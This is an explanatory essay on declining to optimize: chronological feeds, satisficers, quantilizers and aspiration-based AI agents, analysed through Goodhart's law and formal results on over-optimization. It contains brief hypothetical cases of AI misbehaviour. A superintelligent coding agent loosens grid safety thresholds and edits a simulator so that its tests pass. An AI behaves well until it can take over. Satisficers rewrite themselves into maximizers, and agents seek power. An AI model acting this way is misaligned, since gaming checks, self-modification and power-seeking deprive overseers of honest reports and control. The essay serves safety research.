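# When declining to optimize is not safe: unranked feeds, satisficing and quantilizers under scale, manipulation and competition

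## What it means to decline to optimize

A social media platform that has 1,000 new posts for a user must put them in some order. It can show the newest posts first, or it can predict how likely the user is to click on each post and show the likeliest first. A user who reads only the first fifty posts will see a quite different set under each ordering.

The newest-first version, if it shows only accounts the user follows, is a chronological feed. The other version is a form of engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to click, like, share or keep watching. X, formerly Twitter, uses engagement ranking in its "For You" feed, and X (2026) describes the steps in the documentation published with the code. For each post, a model predicts the probability of fifteen things the user might do, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each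 probability by a weight (negative for blocks, mutes and reports), adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total. The model bases its predictions on the user's past behavior, including likes, time spent and profile visits, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

Many other systems choose among more options than they can use. A public office may have more applicants than places, and an AI system can usually come up with more plans than it can carry out. Each could search for the option that scores best, or hold back, either by ignoring merit altogether or by stopping short of the best. Whether holding back deserves its reputation for safety depends a good deal on who can add options, how often the system has to choose, and what its competitors do.

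*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process selects for options that score high on some measure. A *proxy* is the measure a system scores by in place of what its designers want. For instance, a feed might score posts by predicted clicks when its designers want posts that a user will be glad to have read. A *maximizer* always takes the option with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, starts from this as the simplest model of optimization, in which an optimizer takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the largest reward.

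### Goodhart's law and its four forms

A maximizer is only as good as its proxy, and optimizing a proxy can make it less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once someone uses it for control. The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

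In AI research, Goodhart's law now means the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone selects for the proxy. Scott Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separated four ways this can happen and gave a basketball example of each. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) added simple models.

Suppose a coach picks players by height. Height helps, but it is an imperfect guide to skill, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Garrabrant calls this *regressional* Goodhart. In the simplest model, the score is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score selects for noise as well as merit. If merit and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the amount by which a candidate's score exceeds the mean is noise. The coach should expect the tallest candidate to be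 less skilled than their height suggests, but should still pick them. When noise is the proxy's only flaw, the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected merit, so optimizing less gains nothing.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy but the goal doesn't change with it. For example, a teenager who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. A system that only chooses among existing options, without changing them, avoids this mistake.

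Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all. The link between height and skill holds in the ordinary range but breaks down far outside it, which is called *extremal* Goodhart. Restraint helps most directly here, because a coach who searches the whole world for the tallest person will pick Wadlow, while one who picks at random among tall players will almost never end up with someone like him.

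Finally, players who know that the coach wants height can lie about theirs. In *adversarial* Goodhart, people with other goals distort the proxy on purpose. This can take little effort. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator's score equals the regulator's goal plus some other factor, X. A second party favors situations in which its own goal and X rise and fall together. Over all possible situations, this does the second party little good, since its goal and X can just as well both be low. But when the regulator selects for high scores, it also selects for high X, so the situations that remain tend to serve the second party.

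Adversarial Goodhart is also the hardest of the four to see at low optimization pressure. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this is partly because adversaries prefer to wait until testing is over before they start manipulating. It is also because some adversaries are plans or subprograms with their own aims, which the system's search produces only once it is powerful enough to find them. They roughly expect the regressional form to appear first as pressure rises, then the causal, the extremal and the adversarial. Finding no problems at low pressure is therefore weak evidence that none will appear at high pressure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how hard one can optimize an AI model for a learned score before real quality drops. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial effects, because the models of the time were too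 weak to carry out adversarial strategies, and they advised caution in extrapolating from the results.

A reply post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use, and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. The complaint about breadth is fair, because Garrabrant's examples range from people who game a metric to a superintelligent AI that behaves well until it has enough power to take over. In feeds and queues, the adversary is usually someone outside the system who adds a *planted option*, meaning an option they put into the pool because they gain if the system chooses it.

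### Two families of design

Non-optimizing designs ignore merit. Time order belongs here, as in a chronological feed, and so do order of arrival, as in a queue, and the lottery. None of them needs a measure of quality, so none suffers from a bad one. (None benefits from a good one either.)

Weakly optimizing designs use a score but do not seek the highest-scoring option. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose score passes a threshold. A *quantilizer*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each option. It picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution by score, such as the best 1%. This caps the expected harm if options drawn from the base distribution are safe on average.

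The families are not sharply separated. With q at 100%, a quantilizer picks at random from its whole pool, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer. A satisficer's threshold can be adjusted in a similar way, but the threshold rule alone does not prevent it from accepting a very extreme option that passes.

In AI, the research aim behind the weakly optimizing family is called *mild optimization*. It means building AI that pursues a goal without pushing its score to the extreme. Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch set out the problem in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. They imagine an AI that is told to make only 1,000 paperclips and then uses every resource it can get to make sure that it really made 1,000 and that its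 sensors have no faults. They want a system that achieves its goals pretty well, with plans that are clever enough and no cleverer. Game designers already do something like this when they limit how deep a chess program searches, so that a human opponent has a chance. Many AI systems of 2016 were mild because they lacked the resources to optimize more strongly, and Taylor and colleagues warned that this would become harder to rely on as AI improved.

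Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a simpler example, in which an AI asked to paint one car pink paints one car pink and stops. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, distinguishes mild optimization from impact measures, which are easy to confuse with it. Mild optimization limits the resources that go into a decision, while impact measures limit how much change the system decides to cause. An AI that works as hard as it can to keep its impact low is still optimizing fully, so any subtle flaw in the impact measure will come under full optimization pressure.

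### Why restraint looks like a safe default

A proxy's errors do the most harm when something selects for them. Among the 1,000 posts there may be a few that would draw many clicks by making the reader furious. Engagement ranking will favor those posts because they score high. A newest-first feed does not use the proxy, so it does not select for the proxy's errors and will show those posts about as often as they occur.

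Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the idea in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their baseline is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or what its designer wants, and so picks a policy blindly. The best value such an agent can expect is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of things as they stand. They attribute the danger of catastrophe to competence, which they illustrate with a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, a catastrophe is unlikely, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. Now suppose the agent is superintelligent and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when readings cross a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds.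 It then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

The model also has a dial for optimization pressure, λ. The agent chooses the probability distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where P₀ is a uniform random choice among the best blind policies, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P has moved away from P₀. With λ near zero the agent stays close to blind choice. As λ grows, the proxy counts for more. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent beat the contemporary value, provided that some of the blind policies really are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. They also prove that an unrestrained maximizer will fall below their safety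 threshold unless its proxy carries a certain amount of information about the designer's wishes, an amount they argue is impractically large in complex environments. That second proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, which is a strong assumption, and they relax it only partly, by grouping similar outcomes together.

The theorem shows that a good setting exists, but not where it is. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage beyond that point depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Further optimization is useless for the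 goal in what they call the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form, so a designer who does not know the tail has a reason to stop early.

Courts and legislatures have also treated the chronological feed as the default alternative to a ranked one. In March 2026 a Dutch appeals court upheld a ruling that Meta must let Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands view posts chronologically, according to Reuters's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had argued that public debate suffers when users cannot be sure which posts they see and why. The order, set out in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), required Meta to make a user's choice of such a feed persistent. In New York, the SAFE for Kids Act takes effect on January 25, 2027. Covered platforms will then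 need a parent's consent before they give a minor an "addictive feed", which the state's rules define largely as one that selects content using data about the user or the user's past interactions, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). The alternative for users under 18 is a chronological feed of accounts they follow, according to WAMC's *TikTok, Instagram may request selfie to verify age under proposed NY rules* (2025).

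### Three conditions

The model of Marklund and colleagues contains a designer, an agent and an environment. Nobody in it tries to get a particular option chosen, the agent selects its policy once, and no second agent competes with the first. Deployed systems rarely operate under such simple conditions. Outside the model, restraint is safe only if at least three further conditions hold. These conditions are a way of organizing the evidence in the following sections, and nobody has proved that the list is complete.

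Declining to optimize is safe only if those who gain from being chosen do not fill the pool of options. A rule that ignores merit still favors some options over others. A chronological feed favors recent posts, so an account can gain exposure by posting every ten minutes. In a lottery with 1,000 entries, someone who adds another 1,000 of their own will win half the time, however poor the entries are. A maximizer with a decent proxy would have screened out the poor entries. Weakly optimizing designs do some screening, but planted options that score well can crowd the part of the pool from which the system draws. Garrabrant describes adversarial Goodhart as an incentive that arises when someone optimizes for a proxy. Dropping the proxy removes that incentive but leaves an incentive to be early, recent or numerous.

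The number of decisions must also be small enough that even one failure remains unlikely. If each random choice from a mostly safe pool has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent decisions is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1000, or about 0.1%. Over a million decisions it is about 63%, and over a billion we should expect around a thousand failures. AI developers already face this problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give only safe answers in a small test and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. Whether a thousand failures in a billion is tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. A bad post is only a nuisance, but some mistakes by a powerful AI might be irreversible.

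The last condition is that no harder-optimizing rival takes the system's place. A restrained system protects people only while it is the one making the decisions. If users leave for a feed that ranks harder, or a company swaps its cautious AI for one that gets more done, the optimization pressure returns. Companies have a standing motive to make that swap because constraining an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. The restrained system could even build the rival itself, since according to Arbital, building a maximizer may be an acceptable way for a satisficer to finish its task.

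Theorems and simulations can show exactly which assumption a design's safety depends on, but they cannot show that the assumption holds in practice. Controlled experiments measure how a rule change affects people or AI models, but they usually run for a limited time and give manipulators and rivals little room to react. Natural experiments and case records from deployed systems capture those reactions, but they make it harder to identify causes.

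## Theory: stopping at good enough

Satisficing began in economics as a description of how people choose. The standard model was "economic man", who knows all the options, can rank their possible outcomes, and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make, or even can make, such calculations in situations of any complexity. He wanted a model that fits the information and computing power people actually have.

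The main simplification was to replace finely graded payoffs with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more (in 1955 prices) as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. That boundary is the seller's *aspiration level*. Using only two values ignores the difference between $16,000 and $25,000, which would matter to a rational seller who could choose between them. But offers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each one before the next arrives. The seller then can't choose between the two prices, and can only set an acceptance price and take the first offer that meets it.

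Two-valued payoffs also reduce the amount of searching needed. A chess player can look for a clearly won position and then for a move that leads there, without grading every position on the way. Simon estimated that sixteen middle-game moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two test positions, this kind of search left fewer than 100 variations to examine. In 1956 Simon called such behavior "satisficing".

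Write U(a) for the score of an option a, and t for the threshold. The rule is then:

accept any a with U(a) ≥ t

and the search stops at the first such option. Simon's own version was stricter than the one AI researchers usually discuss, because it accepts an option only if every outcome it might lead to is satisfactory. In AI, U(a) usually means expected utility, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so a very good outcome can make up for a terrible one. Suppose the threshold is nine paperclips. A plan with a 90% chance of ten paperclips and a 10% chance of none passes the AI version and fails Simon's.

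### Which acceptable option?

The rule doesn't specify which acceptable option the agent takes. Simon noted that the procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists or that there is only one. The choice among acceptable options matters little to a house seller, since any acceptable price will do. It matters more when U is a proxy, because two acceptable options can differ in ways U doesn't measure.

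Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible plans, of which 50 pass the threshold, and two of those 50 are harmful in ways their scores don't show. If the AI checks plans in random order and takes the first that passes, it will check about 20 on average. Each of the 50 is equally likely to be chosen, so the chance of a harmful plan is 2 in 50, or 4%. A maximizer would choose a harmful plan every time if one had the top score, so random search offers protection. But that 4% figure changes quickly when someone else influences the search.

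| How the search runs | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| Random order | 4% |
| Random order, after an outsider adds 50 harmful plans that pass | 52% |
| One harmful plan in tenth place, the rest in random order | about 64% |
| One harmful plan in first place | 100% |

Someone who wants a harmful plan chosen doesn't need to control the whole order. Putting the plan tenth is usually enough, because most of the time none of the first nine passes. The threshold doesn't stop a harmful plan that passes it, and raising it can make things worse. If only ten plans still pass and both harmful plans are among them, the chance of choosing a harmful one under random order rises to 20%.

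This can also happen without an outsider. In an AI system, the procedure that generates plans also sets their order, and a good planner tends to generate high-scoring plans early. If it generates the highest-scoring plan first, the satisficer will take the same plan as a maximizer.

### Satisficers that become maximizers

In the LessWrong forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) asked what happens when a satisficer can rewrite itself. A satisficer with a threshold of nine expected paperclips is done once it is 90% sure of having made ten. It doesn't try to turn the universe into paperclips or obsessively count the ones it has.

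Suppose a satisficer hasn't reached its threshold yet, and the strategy that would reach it is complicated. A maximizer in its place would have at least as high an expected utility, because a satisficer sometimes passes up the best option. So if some strategy reaches the threshold, the satisficer can also reach it by turning into a maximizer and leaving the strategy to the maximizer. For an agent that can easily modify itself, this may be the simplest route. Armstrong concluded that, unless designers find a very good way to ban this change, we should assume satisficers are as likely as maximizers to be dangerous.

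The argument shows that becoming a maximizer is an acceptable option for a satisficer. The word "want" in the title overstates this, because a satisficer has no preference among acceptable options. Whether it chooses this one depends, as before, on how early its search reaches it.

A commenter on the post described a case in which a satisficer can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is an expected total of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine right away, or turn them down and get ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, which makes her expected total 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the ten, raising the expected total to nine, so she rewrites herself as one.

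Sally could avoid the rewriting by choosing a whole strategy in advance, as another commenter pointed out, but the only strategy that meets her threshold is the one a maximizer would follow. The example works because nine is the most she can expect under any strategy. With a threshold of 8.5, she could stay as she is. The pressure to become a maximizer therefore depends on how close the threshold is to the best the agent can do, which designers may not know.

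The problem is hard to fix. One possible fix is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold again. But a reply under Armstrong's post points out that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, so that no new information could lower its estimate. A later Armstrong post, *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), describes a "doubly-bounded satisficer" that does not turn into a maximizer, at least not directly, though Armstrong adds that the design isn't directly useful for anything.

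### Checking without end

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different worry in *Superintelligence* (2014), similar to the earlier example of an AI that uses everything it can get to check its 1,000 paperclips. Such an AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it might never stop checking.

This problem is serious for an agent that maximizes its probability of success, but less serious for one that accepts any probability above 99%. Suppose the second agent starts out 10% unsure and each count halves its doubt. It stops after four counts, when its doubt is below 1%. With a threshold of 99.9999% it would need 17 counts, which is still not many. But if there is a 0.1% chance that the sensors themselves are faulty, no amount of counting will get it to 99.9999%, so it has a reason to keep looking for other ways to make sure, as it would with any threshold it couldn't reach.

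*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes the same failure in a simple learning agent, which chooses repeatedly among actions whose payoffs it has to discover. The agent values each action by multiplying the action's share of past trials by how far its payoff is above or below the aspiration level. If an action is above the level, each further trial makes it more attractive, and the agent settles on it. If the level is so high that every action falls short, the actions tried most look worst, so the agent keeps switching and never settles.

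Another commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that a threshold on expected utility accepts a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The commenter suggested capping the value of each outcome at nine paperclips instead, which rules the gamble out. But an agent that maximizes this capped value is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It gains from every reduction in the risk of ending up below nine, so Bostrom's worry applies to it in full. Simon's original rule would also reject the gamble, but it would reject most real plans too, since nearly any plan could go wrong somehow.

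### Retargetable decision-makers

A satisficer might also be dangerous without building or becoming anything else. Alexander Turner and others had earlier shown that, in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions is to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that this tendency doesn't depend on picking the best policy.

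The key property of a decision rule here is whether it is *retargetable*. A decision rule takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some way of swapping values between outcomes always turns a preference for A into a preference for B.

In their main example, the video game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him at once, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. In two of them, death has the highest utility. For each of those two, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives an assignment in which survival is best. A maximizer therefore survives under four of the six assignments. The table shows the results for other decision rules.

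| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 67% |
| Random among all endings | 6 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

The averages are equal because, over the six assignments, each ending gets each utility equally often. Two of the three endings involve surviving, so survival averages two-thirds however hard the agent optimizes.

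The general theorem uses the same kind of counting. Suppose every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two settings share any of these rearrangements. Then among all the rearrangements of any one setting, those that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to one. An agent that is alive and has resources can reach more outcomes than one that is dead or lacks resources, so B will often be the set of outcomes that require power.

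Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result covers maximizing, minimizing, taking the best of k random draws, satisficing by picking at random among acceptable outcomes, and quantilizing from a uniform base distribution. It also covers Boltzmann choice, in which an option's probability grows exponentially with its utility. More generally, it covers any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options. It doesn't cover a "stubborn" rule that makes the same choice whatever the setting.

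The random choice that is dangerous here differs from the random behavior that Marklund and colleagues found safe. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish driving to a random destination from turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that moves at random rarely gets far, whereas one that picks an outcome at random and then competently brings it about has to stay alive to do so. A satisficer that chooses among complete plans is more like the second agent.

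The theorem counts possible utility functions, but designers don't pick one at random. Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. Their results do not apply if the system's decision-making isn't retargetable, and are no cause for concern if the system is aligned with human interests. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and illustrate this with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. An early algorithm, DQN, was too weak to learn to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not make it go anywhere else. Go-Explore, which explores far better, is probably much easier to redirect. They argue this from how such algorithms behave and did not train any agents to test it.

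Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from counting to prediction. He targets the earlier theorem by Turner and others, but expects many of his points to apply to its successors. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would favor robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more rearrangements that favor a crime. None of this makes it more likely that the person could easily have become a criminal.

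Thorstad also replaces the model's single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so by the counting argument most agents should go there. If they would, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that one sheep-counting state is about as good as another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do.

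This criticism seems right when applied to predictions about particular trained systems. Training is supposed to make some utility functions far more likely than others, and the theorem contains no model of training. Other formal work doesn't settle the matter for satisficers. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli's result still supports a narrower point that is important for weakly optimizing designs. If the utility function is bad in a way that rewards power, a rule of "good enough" doesn't by itself remove the reward.

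### Keeping expectations inside a target

A satisficer's threshold sets no upper limit on the score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the threshold with a target set, which it calls an aspiration. The designer lists quantities to track and specifies which combinations of their expected totals are acceptable. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to buy ten oranges or apples, in any mix, for at most one euro apiece.

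The hard part is keeping to the target over many steps when chance affects the results. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs*, an introduction to this line of research, starts with the simplest case, in which the expected value of one variable must equal a given number. Suppose an agent should make six paperclips on average. It first works backward from the end of the task to find the range of expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action. If one machine can produce anywhere from zero to eight paperclips on average, the agent may use it, because six is in that range.

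The machine then either runs smoothly, which allows a total of zero to 12 paperclips, or jams, which allows zero to four. Each happens half the time. Six was three-quarters of the way up the old range, so the agent now aims three-quarters of the way up the new one, for nine paperclips if the machine runs smoothly and three if it jams. These targets still average six, and both are below the most the agent could make.

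Sometimes the action the agent has picked cannot hit the target. A fast machine that makes eight to 12 paperclips would overshoot. The agent can then use it half the time, aiming for eight, and otherwise use a slow machine that makes zero to four, aiming for four. (In that case it does have to get everything it can out of the slow machine, so the method avoids maximizing in many situations but not in all.)

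With several quantities, the ranges become many-sided shapes. Dima and colleagues approximate each shape by a simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, and then shift and shrink the target until it fits inside. They prove that the expected totals will end up in the original target set. The proof assumes that the target was achievable, that no state recurs, and that the agent has a correct model of a finite environment, including all the probabilities. They also report promising preliminary results from experiments with a learning agent that tracked only one quantity.

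The guarantee covers only the averages of quantities the designers thought to track. An agent that should make six paperclips on average may make none half the time and 12 the other half. In the example with 1,000 plans, the two harmful ones would still pass if the designers weren't tracking harm. If they can describe the harm in advance, they can track its probability and require that it stay below, say, 1%.

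The method leaves Simon's gap open, since it allows any procedure for picking the next candidate action, but designers now know where the gap is and can fill it. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that make the total less variable, that stay close to a default policy learned from humans, or that avoid states from which the agent could throw its environment into disorder. They advise against fully optimizing any of these safety criteria, and propose a random choice weighted toward the safer actions. These criteria may matter more than the target. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would still apply to an agent that picked at random among all options with an expected total of exactly six, because its choice would depend only on expected utility. Favoring actions close to a human policy would make the choice depend on other information as well.

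A newer proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), keeps the weighted random choice but drops the target. The AI's objective is a measure of how well humans can achieve their own goals, now and later, with extra weight on those who have little power left. To maximize this measure "softly", the AI picks each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's value and is always negative. If two actions have values of −1 and −2, the AI picks the better one two-thirds of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 10. Keeping β finite is meant to avoid the risks of over-optimization, but how much protection this gives depends on the value of β, which is as hard to set as λ in the model of Marklund and colleagues.

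## Theory: choosing at random among the better options

A satisficer's threshold does not determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer makes that choice with a controlled random draw. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups the two designs as ways to limit optimization. Both rely on the intuition that finding a way to cheat the score takes more optimization pressure than finding the behavior the designers wanted.

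Write p(a) for the probability of option a under the base distribution. The agent works down from the highest-scoring option until the base probabilities add up to q, then draws one of these options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. The probability of choosing option a is therefore

Q(a) = p(a)/q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 if it is below

An option that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. With q at 10%, five plans might work out like this:

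| Plan | Score | Base probability | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| B | 60 | 4% | 40% |
| C | 50 | 15% | 50% |
| D | 30 | 40% | 0% |
| E | 10 | 40% | 0% |

A maximizer would choose plan A every time, while the quantilizer chooses it one time in ten. Only five of plan C's 15 percentage points fit into the top 10%.

The base distribution matters as much as q. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Suppose an AI is asked to reduce cancer, and one way to get a high score is to make more people die of something else first. Human researchers almost never propose this, so the quantilizer will rarely choose it, however well it scores. A uniform distribution doesn't give this protection, because it makes a bizarre plan as likely as an ordinary one. Turner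 and Tadepalli applied their theorem about power-seeking to quantilizers that use a uniform distribution.

When q is not too small, the method is simple to carry out. The agent can draw 10,000 options from a model of human behavior, score them, and pick at random from the best 100. With q at one in a billion, it would need about a billion draws to find a single candidate, so it would have to search for good options in some other way. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Dima and colleagues add that the quantilizer's goal has to be a single number, which they consider too restrictive for many applications.

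### Why expected harm has a ceiling

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, meaning the harm that its score misses, and assume for now that c(a) is never negative. By construction, the quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing from the base distribution. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the base distribution's when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%.

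The proof holds for any kind of hidden harm, so designers don't have to list the possible harms, but they do have to know that the base distribution causes little harm on average. If people doing a job cause an average of $5 of hidden damage per decision, a quantilizer with q at 1% will cause at most $500 on average. It reaches $500 only if all the damage comes from options in the top 1%. If the damage is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer will also average $5.

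Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule that keeps the expected hidden cost to at most 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden costs turn out to be.

Suppose an adversary knows the rule before deciding where to put the hidden costs. If the rule makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the adversary can put all the cost on that option and exceed the ceiling. A rule that stays under the ceiling against every adversary must therefore keep every option within that 1/q limit. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within the limit because it gives the best option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

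The adversary can choose the costs but can't predict which plan a quantilizer will draw, whereas it can predict a maximizer's plan because the maximizer doesn't choose at random. If that plan has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, the adversary can put all the cost on it and make the maximizer's expected cost a million times the base distribution's.

Adding a bonus for human-like behavior doesn't solve this. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of score and similarity to humans can still settle on a single option. If the options form a continuum, each option has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss is unlimited. Best-of-n, which draws n options and keeps the best, does much better because it can't raise any option's probability to more than n times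 its base probability. With n = 100, this limit is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1%, but by Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, the expected score of best-of-n can't be higher.

### Setting q

The ceiling holds for any q, so it doesn't tell designers which q to use. In a later argument, Taylor treated the score as an estimate of an option's true value. Suppose that over the base distribution, the score is off by at most k on average. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

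(average score in the top fraction q) − k/q

A smaller q raises both the average score and the possible error. Suppose the average score is 10 over the whole pool, 30 over the top 10% and 45 over the top 1%. The guaranteed value then depends on k as follows.

| Average error k | q = 100% | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 29 | 35 |
| 1 | 9 | 20 | −55 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | −255 |

The best of these settings is 1% when the score is accurate (k = 0.1) and 10% when k is 1. When k is 3, the agent should draw from the whole pool. If even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

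In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes setting q this way in practice. Designers can hold back some of their data, test the proxy on it, and use the result to calculate a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on the proxy's average error in ordinary situations. A better proxy justifies a smaller q. Gillen's proxy is a probability distribution over possible true values, and the bound limits how badly that distribution predicts the real ones. With this kind of bound, the best rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the best rule also drops the highest-scoring options because their estimates are too noisy.

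This is better than picking q by hand, but it needs a tight bound. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%. With a similar overestimate in the table, a designer who can only prove that k is below 1, when it is really 0.1, will choose a q of 10% instead of 1% and give up a third of the average score.

Rare disasters cause the opposite problem. Suppose the score overstates one option in a million by ten million points and is exactly right about the rest. Then k is 10, and even drawing from the whole pool guarantees nothing better than zero. But a test on 10,000 options would miss the bad one 99% of the time, and the score would then look perfect. A statistical bound can account for this only if it assumes a limit on the size of a single error.

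### When hidden effects can be good

So far, the hidden effects could only be losses, but Carey also allows gains. An option's true value is its score plus its hidden effect. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and Carey assumes that its average hidden effect is no worse than −k. This assumes that the demonstrators may have left something out of the score but mostly account for it when they act. The best rule is the one with the highest guaranteed value against any hidden effects that fit this assumption.

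| Possible hidden effects | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, no gains | Quantilizing | Average score in the top fraction q, minus k/q |
| Gains of any size, losses up to c | Maximizing or imitation, whichever guarantees more | Top score minus c, or average score of the base distribution minus k |
| Gains and losses of any size | Imitation | Average score of the base distribution minus k |

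Imitation here means drawing from the whole base distribution, which is quantilizing with q at 100%.

The last row shows a case where quantilizers can fail. Suppose half of the options have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. The demonstrators' average hidden effect is zero, so their record looks safe. If the score ranks the losing half higher, a quantilizer with q at 50% will lose 1,000 every time. Imitation avoids this because it keeps the gains along with the losses. If the gains are known to be at most g, quantilizing has a guarantee again, but it is weaker by g(1 − q)/q, which is 1,000 in this example.

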